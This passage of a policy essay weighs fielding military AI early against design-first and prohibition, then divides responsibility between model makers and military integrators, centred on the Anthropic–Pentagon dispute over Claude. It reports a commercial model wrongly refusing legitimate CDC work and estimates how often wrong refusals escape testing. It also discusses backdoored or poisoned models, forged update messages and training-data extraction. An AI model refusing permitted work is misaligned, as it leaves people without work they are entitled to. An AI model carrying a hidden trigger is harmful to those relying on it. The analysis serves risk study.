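Software is faster to change than a radar set. RAND's own experiment with reflectors supports this, since retraining restored nearly all of the model's score, and so do Ukraine's rapid updates of drone software. However, in the radar contest the defender noticed attacks almost immediately. RAND's argument also depends on the defender noticing the attack, and an enemy who poisons a model or steals a password will try to avoid being detected.

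Another argument is that future weapons may comply with the law of war better than today's. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013) argued that autonomous weapons should not be banned before anyone knows what they will be able to do. He added that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful where there are no civilians, such as a remote desert. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argued that robots might eventually behave better than human soldiers because they don't panic, seek revenge or need to protect themselves.

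These are arguments for continuing research, but they give little support to fielding a weapon first and correcting it later. The possibility that a robot might follow the law in ten years does not make a faulty one acceptable now. Arkin himself later supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

### The case for design first

Some flaws are cheap to fix during design but very expensive to fix once the weapon has been built. Suppose designers leave out a radio link for calling off an interceptor after launch. Early in the design, adding one means finding room for an antenna and a power supply. After the factory has delivered 2,000 interceptors, it means opening every one of them, repeating the flight tests and retraining the crews. The programme office may well decide to do without the link.

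David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma only partly supports settling everything early, because early designers lack the knowledge they would need. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake. For a weapon, that means replaceable parts, complete records and a safe way to update the software. The January strategy advocates speed, but it also calls for careful design to make parts replaceable. It directs programme managers to enforce modular designs so that other companies can connect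 new components without the original contractor's help.

Advocates of design first also point out that a compromised system may give no sign of trouble. In the tests that GAO reviewed, operators failed to notice intruders for weeks. No one will ask a later developer to repair a fault that has gone unnoticed.

Their most serious objection is that an unintended engagement can't be undone. A software company can restore a customer's deleted files from a backup. The Army could have corrected Patriot's definition of a missile after the system shot down the Tornado, but that would not have brought back the aircraft's crew.

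### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban go further and argue that some failures cannot be anticipated at any stage. The Red Cross calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable" and contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is easy to foresee, according to the Los Angeles Times. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports.

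Several earlier findings support this argument. Tests sample only some conditions, and an enemy can look for the ones they left out. Two opposing systems may also interact in ways that neither side's designers could study. Even a careful designer therefore can't rule out harm, and if that harm is irreversible, even a fast repair comes too late. In that case, the only reliable protection is not to use the weapon.

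Designers might reply that they can limit harm without knowing its cause. The counter that locks a destroyer's launcher after two automatic launches limits the damage whether the fault is a coding error or a poisoned classifier. Such limits are most convincing for a weapon that has little to hit by mistake, such as a deep-water mine, and much less so for a drone that searches a busy road, because its first mistake could kill a family.

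A ban on unpredictable weapons would also require people to anticipate failures, because somebody would need hazard analysis and tests to decide which weapons are too unpredictable. Most weapons fall somewhere between the Phalanx gun, which follows narrow rules near its own ship, and a drone that keeps learning during a patrol and could behave differently each day. The proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply. It would cover even a perfectly predictable weapon, so it rests on a moral objection as well as on the fear of failure.

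Neither ban would have prevented the strike on Minab or the operation against the Chinese cargo ship. People made those decisions, and the software involved was not an autonomous weapon. The argument for prohibition is strongest for weapons that search large areas where civilians live, and for weapons that change their own behaviour in service.

### Whether anyone notices

The harm that a fault does before its repair depends on how long people take to notice it as well as how long they take to fix it. Suppose forces use a system u times a day and a fault spoils a share r of those uses. If it takes D days to notice the fault and R days to get the repair to every unit, the expected number of bad uses is

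N = u × r × (D + R)

A fault that affects 1% of 200 daily uses causes two bad uses a day. If people notice it after three days and take a week to repair it, N is 20. Cutting the repair time from a week to a day reduces N by 60%, to 8. If the fault stays hidden for 90 days, N is 194, and the same faster repair reduces it by only about 6%, to 182.

Fast repair therefore helps most when the fault is obvious. Jamming is obvious because the pilot sees the video disappear. The Predator's unencrypted video was harder to notice as a fault, because the aircraft flew normally while militants watched the feed.

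The formula assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, but failures caused by an enemy may not. An attacker with a backdoor in a recogniser can leave it unused for two years and then trigger it during an invasion. Operators might notice within an hour, but the battle could be decided by then.

Fielding first therefore requires good monitoring, but the evidence on monitoring isn't reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, as Pentagon guidance from 2021 recommends. The office that helps teach staff about this guidance had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are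 too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but officials can't promise to correct a system quickly if they don't know whether anyone will monitor it.

Whether forces find failures after fielding also depends on what they measure. The January strategy requires measuring how quickly units adopt AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions. A drone that destroys many trucks would do well on all of these measures even if some of the trucks carried civilians. Someone has to check what the drone hit to find that fault, but the Pentagon has cut the teams that look for civilians near targets.

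A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority for operational tests, according to the National Law Review. This could shorten the time between a complaint and a repair, because users and testers would work together, but it could also leave the command evaluating systems it had bought itself.

### Whether the harm and the repair are small

Losing a drone to discover a weakness is acceptable, especially if the drone costs a few hundred dollars and carries no one. The repair may follow within days. But even a visible disaster does not guarantee a quick correction. A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White only 11 days after another had shot down the Tornado. A software patch might not have saved White, since soldiers had also broken launch procedures, but the first accident did not lead to a sufficient correction in time.

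The cost of repairs varies widely, from a remote update of Ukraine's acoustic stations to upgraded components for the Predator's video. Retraining a learned model looks cheap because it only replaces the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, but it may leave a backdoor in place or break something that used to work. The developer also has to test the new version, which often takes longer than retraining.

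AI can write a software patch in minutes, but since September 2026 Pentagon rules have treated AI-generated code as unverified. According to MeriTalk, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. This review limits how much time AI can save on the most dangerous faults, but it's sensible because a hurried repair to a launch rule could be worse than the original mistake.

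An update channel makes repairs easier, but an enemy can also attack it. If headquarters can correct 10,000 drones overnight with one message, an enemy who forges such a message might disable them all. Before the first drone leaves the factory, the designers have to decide how it will recognise a genuine update.

### What delay costs

When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). He is right that waiting can kill people, but the case for fielding a system early depends on whether waiting would kill more people than the faults that further testing would find.

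At a hypothetical base, enemy drones kill one person every 10 days on average. A new defence would stop half of the attacks, but its testers want another 60 days, and waiting that long would mean about three preventable deaths. If the defence has an undiscovered fault, and using it for those 60 days carries a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard, the expected loss from the fault is 1.5 lives, so fielding at once looks better. Waiting looks better if the chance is above 2%, because the expected loss is then more than three lives.

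Nobody will know whether the true figure is 1% or 3% until the tests are complete, so the calculation can't settle the matter by itself. It also leaves out the legal duty to protect civilians and the risk that shooting down an airliner starts a wider war. But it shows that a universal rule in favour of speed can't be right, because at a base that nobody is attacking, the same delay would cause no deaths, while fielding the system early would endanger airliners just as much.

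The base could also make limited use of the defence, by running it in recommend mode or by allowing automatic fire only in a small area when no airliner is within range. It would get part of the benefit while the tests continued. The Pentagon's conditional approvals for drone defences allow for such limited use, and they are a better model than the January strategy's general claim about risk.

Advocates of speed can fairly object that a force that waits learns more slowly, and may start the next war with systems that have never faced a determined enemy. This example omits that drawback, but exercises against a strong red team would make up for some of the lost learning without putting a faulty weapon into use.

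### Which faults can wait

The table applies these tests to faults like those in earlier cases. The last column assumes that forces use the system without special restrictions.

| Fault | When people would notice | Harm before a repair | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy starts to jam a drone's radio frequency | On the next flight | Lost drones and missed targets | Yes, if the radio is easy to replace |
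| A recogniser wastes weapons on a new type of decoy | Within days or weeks, if people review the footage | Wasted weapons | Usually |
| The software's definition of a missile also fits a landing aircraft | Probably after the first shootdown | Deaths | No |
| The written goal gives no weight to wrongful engagements | Perhaps never, if nobody checks who died | Deaths, in every unit that uses the software | No |
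| The model contains a backdoor | When the enemy uses it | Whatever the enemy planned | No |
| The system keeps no record of who changed its data | When investigators need the record | Other faults stay hidden | No |
| Operators can't stop an engagement | The first time they need to | Deaths | No |

Designers have to look for faults before fielding a weapon, even though they can't be certain of removing them. For example, they can't prove that a large training set contains no backdoor. If they can't reduce the risk enough, they have to restrict the weapon's use.

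Whether a fault can wait also depends on how the system is used. Confusing ambulances with trucks may be tolerable in a recogniser on a surveillance drone whose footage an analyst always checks, but not on a drone that attacks without confirmation. A developer who later connects the recogniser to a weapon therefore creates a new design problem, even if the code stays the same, and can't rely on the original decision that the fault could wait.

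Even faults that can wait until after fielding require some work before it. Designers have to provide recordings that show what went wrong, parts that a maintainer can replace and a secure way to deliver the repair. They should also agree with the programme office on what each postponed fault would look like in use, who has to repair it and by when. GAO found that programmes sometimes leave known weaknesses uncorrected, so the agreement should also specify when forces must stop using the weapon if the repair hasn't arrived.

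## Whether makers of general-purpose AI can leave the problem to military developers

The designers of an air-defence system know they are building a weapon, but a company that trains a general-purpose model may not. If an integrator later connects the model to a targeting system, the company has designed part of that system without planning to.

### How a civilian model reaches a targeting system

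Engineers can adapt a civilian model by training it further on military data. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car's vehicle-recognition network, which could be retrained to recognise military aircraft. This technique, called transfer learning, needs only a small new dataset and changes only a small part of the network.

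Companies also adapt much larger models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes commercial laboratories that work with armed forces to retrain their own models on military data. It also mentions a proposal to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise objects on a battlefield. DALL-E itself might never be installed in a weapon, but its mistakes could still affect one if the weapon's recognition system were trained on slightly inaccurate generated pictures of vehicles.

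An integrator can also skip the extra training and connect a model directly to military data and software. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed account of how the military came to use its model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic delivers each version to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it before it is approved for operations. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests, and it can't see what military users ask the model.

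### What the model brings with it

The integrator inherits training data that it can't fully audit. Developers of military systems normally have to meet a traceability requirement, which means documenting every part and where it came from. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models can't meet this requirement, because their makers collect text and images from across the web and rely on many people to label data and rate answers. Any of those people could insert a backdoor or give misleading ratings. Even a complete list of sources would not solve the problem, because a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions look like any others.

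Feldman and colleagues point out that an enemy can download a public model and search it for weaknesses, many of which probably survive in the military version because the adaptation changed so little. They add that there is often only one "best" model for a task, so several weapons could share a single flaw. Khlaaf and colleagues claim that attacks that transfer across all existing general-purpose models are always possible. Attacks have failed to transfer in some experiments, so this is too strong as a general rule, but a single attack that transfers would be enough for an enemy.

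Khlaaf and colleagues worry most about personal data. Commercial models learn from information about civilians, and an enemy could use what a model has learned to identify and target people. Researchers have recovered training data from models just by querying them, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data have sometimes exposed that data. A military integrator can't fix this, because the information is in a public model that the enemy can use without access to the integrator's version.

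A general-purpose model also brings goals from its earlier training. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because rules that suit a public chatbot stopped specialists from doing legitimate work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A tendency to invent plausible claims, as in the report on the Chinese cargo ship, is harder to notice than a refusal.

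One alternative is to build models for military use alone. Feldman and colleagues expect such models to be significantly more secure but more expensive. Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to assess the idea, though they acknowledge that it wouldn't fix the models' inaccuracy or stop an enemy from extracting data through queries. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, as saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", but US policy has since moved firmly toward using commercial models.

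### What only the integrator knows

The strongest reason to leave responsibility with the military side is that a model's maker doesn't know the mission, the rules of engagement or the enemy. On ships with Aegis, according to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares sets of automatic behaviours that the captain can activate. Nobody at an AI company could prepare these, because some of the information is secret and much of it changes from one deployment to the next.

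Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The company also has no way to monitor a model whose prompts it can't see.

The maker of a general-purpose AI also couldn't approve individual military uses fast enough. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the company's limits, but only if the Pentagon called in real time to request each one. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a phone call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational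 uncertainty.

These are good reasons for the military to decide what the system is for, but an integrator may still be unable to find or repair a fault inside the model.

### What only the maker can repair

An integrator may be able to inspect every parameter in a model and still not know why it mislabels a truck. The integrator can add filters around the model or train it further, but further training may not remove the fault. According to the evidence in the California case, Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one.

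The maker also has a record of how the model fails, from watching it during training, testing it on many tasks and hearing complaints from customers in other fields. In January 2026, Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed limits on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations.

The maker's knowledge is also limited, because a company that has never seen a military radar picture can't say how often its model would misread one. Neither side seems to have published a test of how often Claude would choose a wrong target, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement that Claude isn't ready. But a buyer that wants to overrule that judgement needs its own evidence that the model can do the job, and a statement that the use would be lawful doesn't provide it.

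### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing wider use of Claude in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

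For the Pentagon, the issue was control. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

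Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and the Pentagon made it formal on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for the company on March 26, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports, and a final ruling for it on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found that the company was not covered by the first law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage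 or subvert a system.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that this law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

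The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on rehearing appears to be public.

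The parties have not settled either. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces remarks Michael made on CNBC on November 20, when he said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the California court's account, and he may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

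### Whether a supplier can compromise a system

In his memo of March 2, which the Pentagon used to justify the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". This would plainly be a compromise if an enemy did it, and a supplier could cause the same harm without thinking of itself as an enemy. Designers therefore have reason to include suppliers in a threat model, though how serious the threat is depends on how a supplier could disable or change the system.

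Remote control is the easiest to rule out. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery to the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Michael called such interference "reasonably likely" in a March 17 declaration but dropped the claim a week later. The company could, however, switch off a model that a military office used on the company's own servers.

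The memo also warned that Claude would "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The evidence contradicts this, because a model doesn't change after delivery. Its performance can still fall if the enemy or the surroundings change, but that would happen with any supplier's model.

The government then argued mainly that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. This is technically possible, and testers could easily miss a hidden trigger. But Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do it, and many other suppliers of military software could try the same. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth's plan to buy from other companies therefore removes Anthropic's contract limits, but testers would still face much the same technical problem.

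The appeals court gave more weight to restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Pentagon feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, which appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also cited evidence that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation as a breach of its terms. Lin gives a milder account of what seems to be the same objection, in which an unnamed executive talking with a software vendor questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

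A refusal at the wrong moment is dangerous whatever the company's motives, but testers are much more likely to find a restriction if the supplier has told them about it. Suppose a new version of a model wrongly refuses one military prompt in 1,000. A unit that sends 10,000 prompts a day would get about ten wrong refusals daily, yet a test of 300 random prompts would have a 74% chance of finding none. If the supplier lists the subjects on which the model tends to refuse, as a saboteur would not, testers can concentrate on those and find the problem quickly.

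The integrator can then design for a refusal as it would for a failed sensor. It can keep a fallback ready, such as an earlier approved version, a second company's model, or a procedure staff can follow without AI. It needs a fallback anyway, because a supplier may go out of business or a government may ban it.

### What the Pentagon asked of companies in June

On June 4, between the designation and the two main rulings, Michael said at a Washington Post event that AI companies "have a responsibility" to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. He was not talking about integrating models into American weapons.

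His two positions are therefore compatible. A government can want companies to keep a dangerous tool from criminals and foreign enemies while insisting on unrestricted use for its own forces, as it does with explosives. But in his June remarks he concedes that some safety work belongs to the maker. The maker decides what the model learns and who can use it, and no military integrator can protect the public version.

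The two demands are also hard to satisfy with one model. A company may train a model to refuse certain requests to stop outsiders from misusing it, but the appeals court treated such built-in restrictions as support for the Pentagon's fears. Separate versions can reduce the conflict. Claude Gov already lacks some of the commercial version's safeguards, and its one monitoring tool can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. But with two versions, the maker has to keep both secure, and each customer has to receive the right one.

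### Dividing the work

The military side can take over some tasks if the maker gives it enough information and access. The table shows a proposed division of tasks, based on what each side can know and change.

| Task | Who has to do it | What the other side must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the training data and the people who rate answers from tampering | Maker | Security requirements in the contract |
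| Record what the model learned from, where it fails and what it refuses | Maker | A general description of the planned use |
| Choose missions, permitted targets and the cost of each kind of mistake | Military | A frank account of the model's limits |
| Test the complete system against a likely enemy | Integrator and government testers | Full access to the exact version, and advance notice of a new one |
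| Watch for failures in use | Military | A list of known warning signs |
| Remove a fault from the base model | Maker | Examples of the failure |
| Keep harm small when the model is wrong or refuses | Integrator | Early warning of any restriction or withdrawal |

The maker can't leave the first two tasks to the integrator, because nobody can reconstruct a model's training from the finished model. If the maker's records are incomplete, the integrator should treat the model as untrusted. The integrator might let it summarise documents that an analyst checks, but not let it release a weapon.

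This arrangement is weakest when a model needs repair. Anthropic can't see military prompts, so it learns of a failure only if the Pentagon reports it. Even then, the best example of the failure may be a secret image from an operation. The integrator could build an unclassified imitation that triggers the same mistake, but someone would have to check that it does, and that a new model that handles the imitation also handles the original. Until then, the integrator has to restrict the system's use.

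Testers can search for weaknesses much more thoroughly if they have the model's weights, but each extra copy gives an enemy another chance to steal them. The maker could let testers use the weights on a secure government computer, which is safer than sending a copy to each contractor.

The maker also has to say when it thinks a use is beyond the model's abilities. Anthropic did this through a contract limit that it had no technical means to enforce. A written warning with supporting test results would give the integrator more useful information. But it would give the company less power to prevent the use, so the Pentagon might accept it and Anthropic might not.

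Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no supplier can then switch it off or withdraw it. The integrator can also study and retrain it freely. But the original maker may not know that the military is using the model and has no duty to repair it, and the enemy can download an exact copy. An integrator who chooses such a model to escape a supplier's control has to take on the maker's work, including repairs, while knowing less than the maker about how the model was trained.
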